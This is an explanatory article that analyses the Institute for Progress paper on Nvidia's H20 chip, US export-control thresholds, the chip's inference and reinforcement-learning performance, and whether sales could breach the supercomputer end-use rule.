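# "The H20 Problem": the Institute for Progress paper on gaps in US chip export controls

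## The paper, the H20 chip and the export rules it was built to satisfy

"The H20 Problem: Inference, Supercomputers, and US Export Control Gaps" is a policy paper about the H20, a computer chip that the American company Nvidia designed for sale in China. The Institute for Progress (IFP) published the paper on 15 April 2025. IFP's staff pages *Tim Fist* and *Tao Burga* both list it; Fist directs the institute's emerging-technology policy and Burga is a technology fellow there. A week before the paper came out, Fist told a US House subcommittee that IFP is a nonprofit, nonpartisan research organisation working on innovation policy (Fist 2025, *Written Testimony of Tim Fist*).

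IFP argued that American export controls had a gap. They limited how fast a chip could calculate. The H20 calculates slowly enough to pass, but it has very fast memory, which a chip needs to run AI models once they are built. Since running models has become part of building them, IFP argued, another 1.3 million H20s would help Chinese companies a great deal. It also argued that the sales were probably already illegal under an end-use control (a rule that restricts an item because of what the buyer will do with it), since the chips would likely end up in supercomputers. The paper draws at several points on *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a March 2025 report by Gregory Allen for the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

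### Training, inference and memory

A large language model is a very long list of numbers called weights. Training sets these numbers by repeatedly running the model over enormous amounts of text, measuring its errors and adjusting the weights slightly. This usually takes thousands of linked chips weeks or months. Inference is running the trained model to produce output.

Inference has two phases. In prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. In decode, it generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each new token, the chip must fetch the weights from memory again, and it does little arithmetic on each number it fetches. So a fast processor can spend much of decode waiting for data.

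How long the processor waits for data depends on memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can move between its memory and its processor each second. If a model's weights fill 70 gigabytes and the chip moves 4 terabytes per second (TB/s), one pass through the weights takes 17.5 milliseconds. Each pass produces one token for a given user, so a single user can get at most about 57 tokens a second, however fast the processor is. Operators get more out of each pass by serving many users at once. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) eases this bottleneck by stacking memory chips in layers beside the processor, in the same package, with thousands of short vertical connections between the layers. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide to the export rules by Barath Harithas and Andreas Schumacher, puts traditional memory at 25 gigabytes per second and modern HBM at 3.35 TB/s, more than 130 times as fast.

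IFP gives three reasons why inference matters to a government worried about who builds the best models. Developers use existing models to write synthetic data for training new ones. They also use reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts at a problem and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones; producing those attempts is inference. And "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 give better answers when they spend more computation on each question. IFP also cites an estimate from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that inference accounted for 40% of the use of the company's chips by February 2024, up from 10% six or seven years earlier. That figure mostly reflects how many people were using AI, and would have risen even if inference had contributed nothing to new models. The argument about reinforcement learning is stronger, because inference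 is part of that training process and a shortage of it slows the training down.

### From the H800 to the H20

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China on 7 October 2022. A chip needed a licence only if it crossed both a computing-power threshold of 4,800, on a scale explained below, and a threshold of 600 gigabytes per second for its interconnect, the link over which chips exchange data. Nvidia's A100 and its new H100 crossed both.

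Officials expected Chinese buyers to fall back on the V100, a chip from 2017. They also assumed that Nvidia would need years to produce a new chip tailored to the limits, according to the government sources who spoke to CSIS. Instead, Nvidia modified its existing chips. Its processors contain tiny electrical fuses, which the company ordinarily blows to disable defective parts. Nvidia blew fuses on finished A100s to slow their interconnect without reducing their processing power, and the resulting chip, the A800, complied with the rules. The H800, a version of the H100, took some minor re-engineering. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) gives both chips a link speed of 400 gigabytes per second, while Harithas and Schumacher give 300 for the H800. Both figures are well below the limit.

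The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on H800s. Former officials told CSIS that the US government had understood the problem by December 2022, but it did not correct the rules until October 2023. Nvidia disclosed more than $9 billion in sales to China for the year to 31 October 2023, although some of that was for chips with little use in AI.

In its correction of 17 October 2023, BIS dropped the interconnect limit. According to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, BIS also wanted to reach weaker chips, because a buyer can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. It therefore lowered the threshold for computing power to 1,600. That change alone would have covered gaming cards and discontinued products, so BIS added two tests. One measures performance density, or computing power per unit of chip area,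 as a rough sign of how modern a chip is. The other considers whether the maker designed or marketed the chip for data centres. BIS was still targeting training, and Export Compliance Daily quotes it as wanting to catch chips "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications".

Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, warned companies that redesigned chips around such a line: "I'm going to control it the very next day." Nvidia had a redesign ready about three weeks after the new rule. On 9 November 2023, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), of the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, revealed three chips for China, the H20, L20 and L2, in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*. They wrote that Nvidia was "perfectly straddling the line" on performance and density. Samples already existed. They are also the source of IFP's statement that the H20 is 20% faster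 than the H100 at inference. Volume production took longer than they expected. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's latest regulation-compliant H20 GPU for China has been delayed* relayed a report that the H20 had slipped to early 2024, and TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) put mass production in the second quarter of that year.

### How the H20 fits under the limits

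The H20 is an H100 with fewer working cores and with HBM3, a recent generation of high-bandwidth memory. To see how exactly Nvidia trimmed it, one has to work through the rule. The version in force when IFP wrote appears in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), and it rests on two quantities:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second) × (bit length of the operation)

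Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

TPP stands for total processing performance. A multiply-accumulate step is one multiplication followed by one addition, the basic operation in neural-network arithmetic. Data sheets already count each step as two operations, so in practice TPP is the data-sheet speed times the bit length. Makers also advertise a higher "sparse" speed, which a chip reaches by skipping zeros, but TPP uses only the dense speed. If a chip works at several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest result.

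IFP lists the H20 at 148 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit format FP16, and 148 × 16 is 2,368. The 8-bit speed of 296 trillion gives the same result, while full 32-bit arithmetic, at 44 trillion, gives only 1,408. The chip's total processing performance (TPP) is the highest of these products, 2,368. The H100 does about 989 trillion dense FP16 operations per second, for a TPP of about 15,800. That agrees with a later report in which IFP puts the H100 at almost ten times the control threshold, if the threshold meant is 1,600.

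The processor die measures about 814 square millimetres. Dividing 2,368 by 814 gives a density of about 2.9, which matches TweakTown's figure. For data-centre chips, the rule has four tests, and a chip that meets any one of them is controlled.

| TPP in the test | Performance density in the test | Licence for China | Result for the H20 (TPP 2,368, density 2.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | Full licence, usually refused | Escapes: TPP too low |
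| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Full licence, usually refused | Escapes: density too low |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Expedited licence | Escapes: TPP 32 points too low |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Expedited licence | Escapes: density 0.3 too low |

The H20's TPP is 1.3% below the limit of 2,400, and its performance density is about 9% below the limit of 3.2. The TPP limit was the one that constrained Nvidia, because a chip with a die of 814 square millimetres reaches a TPP of 2,400 at a density of only 2.95. The large die was an advantage. The applicable area includes the whole logic die, so a disabled core lowers the TPP but still counts towards the area. If Nvidia had put the same computing power on a die smaller than 740 square millimetres, the density would have reached 3.2 and the chip would have needed a licence.

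None of the four tests covers memory bandwidth. Adding memory does not affect the results indirectly either, because the memory stacks packaged with a processor do not count towards its area, according to a Commerce official's briefing cited by CSET. Nvidia could therefore cut arithmetic performance to about 15% of the H100's while improving the memory. The H20 has 96 gigabytes of HBM3 at up to 4.0 TB/s, according to TweakTown, whereas the H100 has 80 gigabytes at about 3.35 TB/s.

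BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) made HBM a controlled item in its own right. It took effect on 2 December, with compliance due by 31 December. BIS wrote that HBM provides the memory capacity and bandwidth that advanced AI models need. The control covers memory with more than 2 gigabytes per second of bandwidth per square millimetre of package, but exempts HBM packaged with a processor if processing is the package's dominant function. Chinese buyers could therefore still import an H20 with HBM3 already on it, although they could no longer freely import HBM3 stacks separately.

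There was a case for exempting HBM packaged with a chip. Huawei and other Chinese firms can use loose HBM to build their own AI chips, whereas a buyer cannot take the memory off an H20 and put it on another processor. Packaged chips were also already subject to limits on TPP and density, but those limits did not cover the property for which BIS had just controlled the memory. IFP calls control of chips packaged with HBM "a natural extension" of the existing rule, and it does seem consistent with that rule. That consistency does not establish how much damage the H20 could do, which depends on how well the chip runs models.

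### The orders of early 2025

SemiAnalysis estimated that Nvidia made more than a million H20s in 2024. IFP treats about that many as already in China, which is a small assumption beyond the production estimate. On 2 April 2025 the news site The Information reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had placed at least $16 billion in new H20 orders. IFP divides this by $12,000 a chip and gets 1.33 million chips, enough to more than double China's stock.

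Tom's Hardware reported H20s selling for $12,000 to $15,000. IFP's figure of 1.33 million chips assumes a price at the low end of that range, and at $15,000 the same $16 billion buys about 1.07 million. Tom's Hardware also gave $200,000 as the price of a server with eight H20s. If part of the money was for complete servers, the count is lower, falling to 640,000 if all of it was. But the report said "at least" $16 billion. Roughly a million chips seems a fair estimate, with 1.33 million towards the top of the range unless the orders were larger than reported.

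IFP also compares the order with Colossus, the data centre of Elon Musk's company xAI, which had 200,000 chips and was then the largest AI cluster in the world. The order contains more than six times as many chips, but Colossus ran on H100s, as IFP says in a footnote, and an H100 does nearly seven times the arithmetic of an H20. Together, the 1.33 million H20s would equal about one Colossus in dense FP16 operations, which matter more for training, and almost eight in memory bandwidth, which matters more for inference.

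IFP also argues that manufacturing capacity used for H20s was lost to customers in the United States and allied countries, because Nvidia could sell every chip it was able to make. This holds only if the H20 needs the same scarce inputs as other chips. It did in 2023 at least. Patel and colleagues pushed back their forecast of when advanced packaging capacity would catch up with demand, because the H20 would use some of that capacity.

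The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation also wanted the sales stopped. In a letter to BIS, which MacKenzie describes in *ARI Urges Commerce to Restrict H20 Chip Exports*, the group added that a restriction would give Washington leverage in its trade dispute with China. The administration seemed to be moving the other way. On 9 April NPR reported, in a story that IFP cites, that the administration had backed off a crackdown on the H20 after a dinner at Mar-a-Lago.

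IFP recommended that BIS stop the shipments with an "is-informed" letter, a notice that a company now needs a licence for specified exports. Nvidia's disclosure shortly after publication made this recommendation moot. IFP also recommended that Nvidia investigate whether its customers were breaking the supercomputer rule, and that BIS write a new rule for inference chips, based on either packaged HBM or memory bandwidth. It wanted the White House to set up a technical team to anticipate gaps in the controls, ideally within the government's AI Safety Institute. To track exported chips, it proposed that BIS reward companies that build in a way to check where the chips are.

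## Engineering evidence: how good the H20 is at running AI models

Little public evidence supports IFP's central technical claim, that the H20 is 20% faster at inference than the banned H100. Patel and colleagues made the claim before Nvidia had started mass-producing the H20, and SemiAnalysis keeps the performance details behind a paywall.

Somala made a narrower version of the claim in *Ban the H20*, published a month before IFP's paper, which cites the article for a different figure. He credited the H20 with 20% more tokens per second at peak and 25% less delay between tokens, but only "at low batch sizes", meaning when the chip works on few requests together. IFP's paper does not include this condition, although the claim depends heavily on it.

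### What the specifications predict

For a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights, or 70 gigabytes, memory bandwidth limits a single user to 57 tokens a second on the H20 and 48 on the H100. The H20's limit is 19% higher, so the disputed 20% claim is probably little more than the ratio of the two chips' memory bandwidths.

In prefill, the chip fetches each weight once and uses it thousands of times, so computing power limits speed instead. Each token takes about two operations per weight, so a 4,000-token prompt to a model with 70 billion weights takes about 2 × 70 billion × 4,000, or 560 trillion, operations. At peak 8-bit speed, the H20 needs at least 1.9 seconds for this, and the H100 needs at least 0.28 seconds.

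The H20 takes 1.6 seconds longer than the H100 to process the prompt but generates each token of the answer 3.4 milliseconds faster, so it breaks even at an answer of about 470 tokens. A short summary of a long document would finish sooner on the H100, while a reasoning model that writes 5,000 tokens before it answers would finish about 15 seconds sooner on the H20. Serving many users at once raises the break-even point. With 16 users in a batch, each pass through the weights still saves 3.4 milliseconds but produces 16 tokens, while each prompt still takes an extra 1.6 seconds. The H20 would then break even only if the answers ran to about 7,600 tokens each.

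These calculations leave out the key-value cache, the intermediate results that a model stores for every earlier token and reads again for each new one. The H20 has a second advantage here because it has 26 gigabytes left for the cache once the weights are loaded, compared with 10 on the H100.

A chip's ridge point is the number of operations per byte fetched from memory above which computing power, rather than memory bandwidth, limits its speed. In *Think Before You Grid-Search*, Liu (2026) puts the ridge point at about 74 for the H20 and 590 for the H100, using 8-bit arithmetic. In the example above, each byte holds one weight and each user needs two operations per weight, so the H20 reaches its computing limit at about 37 simultaneous users and the H100 at about 295. If the cache is ignored, the H100 overtakes the H20 at about 44 users, and at 295 it would produce 6.7 times as many tokens.

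DeepSeek's large models reach that limit later because they are mixture-of-experts models. Each token uses only some of the weights, but a large batch of tokens uses nearly all of them, so the chip fetches more data for each operation. Liu calculated times for a model of this type with 671 billion weights, 37 billion of them active per token, running on 16 H20s. With 64 users and 8,000 tokens of context each, one decode step needs at least 15 to 20 milliseconds of memory traffic, depending on how the operator divides the model among the chips, and only 3 milliseconds of arithmetic. These are theoretical minimums, and Liu had not yet measured the actual speeds.

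### What engineers have measured

Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, runs H20s on a very large scale. Its engineers reported their results for DeepSeek-R1 in *Together with SGLang* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), published on the site of LMSYS, a research organisation. With prompts of 4,096 tokens, each server of eight H20s processed 16,500 input tokens a second and generated 5,700 output tokens a second. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) gives 52,300 and 22,300 for H100 servers, 3.2 and 3.9 times as many.

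That comparison is loose. The H100 test used 2,000-token prompts, which are easier, and spread the work over 12 servers, while Ant Group used one server for prefill and two for decode and had to keep its customers' waiting times within fixed limits. Still, these differences would have to be very large to hide a chip that was 20% faster in all cases.

Ant Group's tests also show the H20 running out of computing power. The engineers used speculative decoding, in which a method that needs little computation guesses several tokens ahead and the full model checks the guesses in one pass. This adds arithmetic but reduces memory reads. With one request per chip, guessing further ahead raised the speed from 43 to 52 tokens a second. With 32 requests per chip, it cut throughput from 675 to 554 tokens a second, because the chip had no spare computing power. Liu's minimum times are consistent with this.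 Scaling up his figures for a similar layout to 512 requests (32 on each of 16 chips) gives about 24 milliseconds of arithmetic per step, compared with 19 of memory traffic.

A fairer test compares the H20 with the H800, which has the computing power and memory bandwidth of an H100 but slower links to other chips. *AReaL-Hex* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested both chips on reinforcement learning for models of 1.5 to 14 billion weights. The H20 generated text at 2.72 times lower cost per token, and the H800 trained at 3.12 times lower cost. These figures are based on assumed rents of $1.85 an hour for an H20 and $5.28 for an H800, which implies that one H20 generated text at about 95% of an H800's speed and trained at about 11%. Memory bandwidth alone would have made the H20 19% faster at generating text, rather than slightly slower.

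One possible reason is that fast chips often don't use their full bandwidth. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (Chen, 2026) timed single-user decode of models with 7 to 8 billion weights on four Nvidia chips, though not on an H20. In the main test, an H100 reached 27% of its peak bandwidth, while an L4, with less than a tenth of the bandwidth, reached 81%. The H100 lost some time waiting for the host computer to launch the many small operations in each pass. If memory traffic fills only 27% of a pass, the H20's 19% bandwidth advantage shortens the pass by about 4%. Larger models spend more of each pass moving data, so the H20 should keep more of its lead on them.

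Results for very large models do favour chips with fast memory. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) describes H20s as still widely deployed in August 2026. The engineers ran a model of 1.6 trillion weights on eight H20s and reached 271 tokens a second for a single user. The best reported figure for Nvidia's much newer B300 was 383.7, or 1.42 times as fast. The B300 has about 46 times the peak computing power in the number formats used and 1.67 times the memory bandwidth. These H20s were a later version with 141 gigabytes of memory, so the result does not apply directly to the 96-gigabyte chip that IFP wrote about.

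The 20% claim is therefore reasonable when a large model generates long answers for a few users at a time. It is wrong for processing prompts and for large batches, and doubtful for small models. IFP could have made a stronger argument from price. At the rental prices Yan and colleagues used, an H20 costs 35% as much as an H800 and generates text almost as fast.

### The order measured against Colossus

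The table compares the order of 1.33 million H20s with Colossus's 200,000 H100s. Measured speeds make the comparison fuller than chip counts and specifications do. The last two rows use speeds derived from Yan and colleagues' tests and treat an H800 as equal to an H100.

| Measure | One H20, if one H100 = 1 | The order, if Colossus = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1 | 6.7 |
| Dense FP16 computing power | 0.15 | 1.0 |
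| Memory bandwidth | 1.19 | 7.9 |
| Memory capacity | 1.2 | 8.0 |
| Text generation, measured | 0.95 | 6.3 |
| Training, measured | 0.11 | 0.7 |

IFP's phrase "over six times the size of Colossus" fairly describes the order's capacity to generate text in that kind of work, but overstates its capacity to train models by a factor of about nine. Colossus also grew. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) lists 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 newer GB200s there by June 2025, and estimates that the H100s and H200s supplied over 70% of the computing power. The order has about 0.7 times the peak computing power of that larger cluster.

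### Whether running models helps to build them

IFP then argues that inference has become part of making better models. There is now plenty of evidence for this in reinforcement learning. Each round of this training has a generation stage, which is inference, and an update stage, which changes the model's weights. Several teams have published how long each stage takes.

*Seer* (Qin, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that generation took 63% to 87% of each round across three models at Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models. The share was highest for Kimi-K2, one of the company's largest models. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that generation used 70% of computing resources for answers of up to 16,000 tokens, and names memory bandwidth as the main constraint. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports lower figures, with generation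 taking 49% of the time on an ordinary workload and 58% with long reasoning.

The length of the answers explains much of the spread. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes two stages of reinforcement learning on the same two models. In the first, which needed little computing, generation took 37% of the time for the smaller model and 23% for the larger. In the second, which involved long reasoning, it took 81% and 87%. The second stage used 1,697 processor-hours, compared with 327 for all the team's other training. These figures leave out pre-training, the most compute-intensive part of building a model from scratch, because the team started from models that others had already pre-trained.

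Chinese engineers had already used H20s this way when IFP published. *StreamRL* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Peking University and the AI company StepFun, reports getting up to 1.33 times as much work for the same money by assigning generation to H20s and weight updates to H800s. Yan and colleagues compared three clusters of equal cost: 32 H800s, 88 H20s, and 24 of each. The mixed cluster finished at least 1.49 times as fast as either of the others. Adding H20s to such a cluster speeds up training because the H800s no longer have to generate text.

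The H20 is not always well suited to generation, however. When a model learns to act as an agent, it may take dozens of turns in a software environment, and at each turn it has to read what has happened so far, which is prefill. *RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, compared six H20s with two H800s, which cost about the same. The H20s needed 49% to 79% of the H800s' time on mathematics problems with few turns and long reasoning, but on a game with many turns, the H800s needed as little as 53% of the H20s' time. Generation also took a smaller share of the total time, 54%, when the agents worked on software tasks, partly because setting up the software environments took 15%. Even so, when Alibaba trained a large model for its coding product on more than 3,000 processors, it used five processors for generation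 for every one that updated the weights.

IFP gives less evidence for the other two ways inference could improve models, synthetic data and longer reasoning, and no figures for how much either contributes. It cites a forecast that inference would use 4.5 times as much computing as training by 2026, but that forecast covers all inference, including ordinary customers' requests. Longer reasoning does suit the H20's hardware, since it consists mostly of decode.

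The policy writer Anton Leicht argues in *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports* that the H20 "remains a chip for deployment, not development", because a country that received only H20s could not build a competitive frontier model. He accepts that the chip helps to improve existing models. On his account, US controls had aimed at China's frontier models and left its wider economy alone, and Beijing had adapted to that. His larger point is that Beijing would take a ban on inference chips as a sign that Washington now meant to hold back AI throughout the Chinese economy, and might respond drastically. Leicht presents this as the best case for exports but does not fully endorse it. He also sees a drawback for the United States, since every H20 that China imports could free a Huawei chip for sale abroad.

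The reinforcement learning results weaken Leicht's distinction because Chinese companies also have H800s, and the two chips together train models faster than either alone for the same money. Leicht is right that the H20 is a poor substitute for a training chip. By Yan and colleagues' figures, it takes about nine H20s to match one H800 at updating weights, while peak computing power would suggest fewer than seven. Benchmarks cannot show whether a ban would provoke Beijing.

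### The H20 and Huawei's chips

IFP argued that Chinese buyers could not get a chip as good as the H20 at home, which makes the H20 matter more. It reported that Huawei's best chip at the time, the Ascend 910C, had about 60% of the H100's inference performance, and that the H20 outperformed the H100. By those figures, the H20 is about twice as fast as the 910C at inference.

On specifications, however, IFP's later report puts the H200 ahead of the 910C by about 32% in processing power and 50% in memory bandwidth. The H200 has the same processor die as the H100, so the 910C must have about five times the computing power of an H20. The research group Epoch AI gives details of the 910C's memory and of its 2026 successors, the Ascend 950PR and 950DT.

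| Chip | Peak computing power, if H20 = 1 | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 1 | 4.0 | 96 |
| Huawei 910C | about 5 | 3.2 | 128 |
| Huawei 950PR | about 3.4 | 1.6 | 128 |
| Huawei 950DT | about 3.4 | 4.0 | 144 |

On paper, the H20 beat the 910C only in memory bandwidth, by 25%, and had far less computing power. A twofold lead in practice would have to come mostly from software. That is partly plausible, because both IFP and Epoch AI judge Huawei's software much less mature than Nvidia's, and IFP adds that Huawei's software often malfunctions in large clusters. But the 60% figure for the 910C and the 20% claim for the H20 come from different tests, so multiplying them together is risky.

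Huawei split its 2026 chip generation between the two phases of inference. The 950PR, which was in mass production early in the year, has cheaper, slower memory and is meant for prefill. The 950DT, planned for the last quarter, pairs the same processor with faster memory for work such as decode. If it performs as specified, it will match the H20's memory bandwidth and exceed its computing power and memory capacity. The H20 would then have better software but no hardware advantage.

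## Legal and circumstantial evidence: whether the chips would go into supercomputers

IFP claims that the H20 sales were probably already illegal under a control that BIS introduced in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The control restricts even fairly weak chips if they are going into a supercomputer in China. BIS was worried about weapons, including the calculations behind nuclear and hypersonic designs, but the control does not require a military purpose, so it can cover a commercial AI cluster.

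### Item, destination and use

The control is section 744.23 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The version in force when IFP wrote appears in BIS's *"Supercomputer," "advanced-node integrated circuits," and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the item, its destination and its use all meet the section's conditions.

The H20 easily meets the item condition. IFP places it in category 3A991 of the US control list or, as part of a computer, in 4A994. A chip belongs in 3A991 if it performs at least 8 trillion operations a second or exchanges at least 150 gigabytes a second with other chips. The H20 performs 296 trillion operations a second and exchanges up to 900 gigabytes a second.

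The destination condition depends on where the supercomputer is. China belongs to Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. IFP points out that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have their headquarters in China, but this part of the rule would not cover a Chinese company's data centre in, say, Malaysia. Since Nvidia designed the H20 for sale in China, most of the chips would presumably have stayed there.

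The use condition is harder. BIS defines a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical maximum of at least 100 petaflops in double precision (64-bit arithmetic) or 200 in single precision (32-bit), within 41,600 cubic feet. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second. The rule covers building, installing, running and repairing such a system, and making parts for it. When BIS answered public comments in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), it gave the example of a chip that goes into a server used in a supercomputer.

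A "system" is any combination of equipment and software that operates together to perform a function. BIS told one commenter that supercomputers typically have thousands of cores working in parallel in one place, connected by a fast network such as InfiniBand or Ethernet. BIS did not mean the term to cover computers that communicate over the internet across long distances.

It is less certain that H20s used for inference would count as part of a supercomputer. Ant Group served DeepSeek-R1 from units of one or two eight-chip servers, so a hall with 5,000 H20s could be running hundreds of separate copies of a model. BIS's broad definition and its mention of ordinary Ethernet suggest that the hall would count as one system, but a lawyer could argue that the copies do not operate together. IFP does not discuss this problem, although its own case raises it, because the more a buyer uses H20s for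 inference, the less it needs to link thousands of them. Chips used for reinforcement learning more clearly form one system, because those that generate text and those that update the weights exchange data throughout the run.

### What the exporter has to know

Even if chips end up in a supercomputer, the seller has broken this rule only if it had "knowledge" at the time of export that they would. In law, "knowledge" also includes awareness of a high probability, which the authorities can infer from a person's conscious disregard or wilful avoidance of the facts.

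BIS tells exporters to look for red flags, meaning abnormal circumstances that suggest an improper use. If there are none, an exporter may rely on what the customer says. If one appears, the exporter must investigate, and unless it finds a good explanation, it should drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS. It cannot protect itself by telling its sales staff not to ask questions, and what one employee knows can count as the company's knowledge.

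IFP cites two red flags from BIS's list, and neither fits very well. One applies to a customer known to develop or produce items for companies in China that are involved with supercomputers, and IFP does not show that the three buyers did so. The other applies when the exporter knows that the customer intends to build supercomputers, which is largely what IFP was trying to establish. IFP also notes that the list is not exhaustive and argues that the size of the order was suspicious in itself, which is a stronger argument. But BIS's own example of a suspicious order is one that does not match the purchaser's needs, and a million AI chips are not an odd purchase for three of China's largest internet companies. The size is a red flag only if orders this large normally lead to clusters above the limit.

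BIS had also kept the exporter's duty fairly modest. One commenter complained that a Chinese operator could quietly upgrade a small installation past the threshold after the sale. BIS replied that it did not expect exporters to collect end-use statements from every computer user in China, only to consider information they received in the normal course of business. But it confirmed that section 744.23 required the same due diligence described in its *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2022), which includes reviewing publicly available information. Nvidia therefore could not safely ignore what Tencent had published about its own H20s.

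IFP wanted Nvidia to do more, perhaps by inspecting data centres and asking customers for the computing power and volume of each cluster. A month later, BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) recommended site visits or independent auditors, but for chips that exceeded the performance limits, which the H20 did not.

The government can stop a shipment without proving that the chips would go into a supercomputer. Under section 744.23(b), BIS can require a licence by sending the exporter an "is-informed" letter, as IFP recommended, saying that there is an "unacceptable risk" of use in, or diversion to, a supercomputer. BIS presumes that it will deny applications for China, but it considers them case by case if an uncontrolled foreign-made item performs the same function. The comparison between the H20 and Huawei's chips could therefore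 matter legally as well as commercially.

### How many chips make a supercomputer

The H20 runs at 74 teraflops (trillion operations per second) in TF32, an Nvidia number format, so IFP calculated that 2,703 chips would reach the threshold of 200 petaflops, or 200,000 teraflops. To keep every cluster below that number, the buyers would have to divide the 1.33 million chips among 494 clusters. American companies rarely build many small clusters when they could build a large one, because large clusters train models more efficiently. IFP concluded that the buyers would cross the threshold unless they deliberately avoided it.

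This does not depend much on the exact size of the order. Even the lowest estimate, 640,000 chips, would need 237 clusters.

IFP then checked whether 2,703 chips would fit within the volume limit. They would need 338 servers at eight chips per server, and 85 racks at Nvidia's recommended four servers per rack. IFP arranged the racks in two rows with aisles between and behind them. This layout would take up a space 19 feet wide, 115 feet long and 7 feet high, or 15,295 cubic feet, which is just over a third of the limit.

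The volume limit gives buyers another way to avoid the definition, though. A data centre of any size would seem to fall outside it if no block of 41,600 cubic feet within the centre holds 200 petaflops, so buyers could spread their chips out instead of building 494 separate clusters. IFP acknowledges that operators may fit fewer than four servers in a rack. With two servers per rack, its layout would take up about 30,000 cubic feet and still count as a supercomputer, but with one it would take up about 60,000 and no longer count. A buyer would probably waste that much floor space only to avoid the rule.

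### Which 32-bit format counts

These figures all depend on TF32 being the right format. TF32 takes 32-bit numbers but rounds them to 19 bits before multiplying, which makes it faster than FP32, the full 32-bit format. The table shows the calculation for both formats and adds DeepSeek's cluster, assuming an H800 has the same computing power as an H100.

| | TF32 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of one H20 (teraflops) | 74 | 44 |
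| H20s needed for 200 petaflops | 2,703 | 4,546 |
| Clusters needed to keep the order under the limit | 494 | 294 |
| Volume at four servers per rack (cubic feet) | 15,300 | 25,400 |
| Volume at two servers per rack (cubic feet) | 30,000 | 50,500 |
| DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s (petaflops) | about 1,000 | about 137 |

BIS's definition refers to "single-precision (32-bit)" petaflops. Single precision is the established name for FP32, and Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), of the University of California, Berkeley, use it that way in *Whack-a-Chip*. But the definition also refers to a system's maximum capacity, which could favour the faster TF32 format, and engineers often speak of TF32 as if it were ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Gupta and colleagues do so themselves when they give the TF32 speed of Nvidia's A100, 156 teraflops, as its "float32" speed.

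BIS has not settled the matter in its guidance. Neither its 2022 answers to exporters' questions nor its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for "Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items"* (2023) addresses it. When a commenter asked which supercomputers were of real concern, BIS replied that its technical parameters were clear and repeated them. The limits on individual chips do not help either, because the H20's TPP is 2,368 whether calculated from FP16 or from TF32 counted as 32 bits. FP32 seems the more natural reading of the text, but an exporter could not be sure.

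IFP's argument from the size of the order holds either way, since 294 separate clusters are hardly more plausible than 494. The volume check becomes less certain because, measured in FP32, a cluster with two servers per rack would be too spread out to count as a supercomputer, however many chips it had.

IFP wrote that the cluster that trained DeepSeek's V3 model was likely in breach of the supercomputer rule, but this depends on the number format used to measure performance. The cluster's 2,048 H800s reach five times the threshold in TF32 but fall almost a third short in FP32, where meeting the threshold would take about 2,985 chips. DeepSeek may have linked more chips at the same site than it used for that training run, but IFP gives no evidence that it did.

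Calling a cluster "in breach" is also imprecise, because the rule applies to anyone who exports chips, or transfers them within China, knowing they are for a supercomputer. A cluster above the threshold does not show what the seller knew, or whether someone in China later put the chips to a new use.

### What Tencent's model shows

For Tencent, IFP had evidence that involved the H20 itself. In November 2024 the company released Hunyuan-Large, an open language model, with a file that names H20s as the chips used for training. IFP argued that Tencent could not have trained the model in a reasonable time on a cluster below the threshold, and so had probably built a larger one. The calculation is:

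Training time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × peak operations per second × MFU)

Training Hunyuan-Large reportedly took 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations. Model FLOP utilization (MFU) is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run uses. On 2,703 H20s, each with a peak speed of 148 trillion FP16 operations a second, the training would take about 113 days at 90% MFU and 253 days at 40%. IFP describes this range as four to nine months and considers the true minimum much closer to nine.

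A footnote in IFP's paper gives 67 to 151 days instead. Those figures match a cluster of 4,545 chips, the largest that stays below the threshold in FP32. IFP does not explain the difference, but it may have used FP32 in an earlier version and switched to TF32 without updating the footnote. The difference matters to the argument because a company limited to slow chips might well accept a five-month training run.

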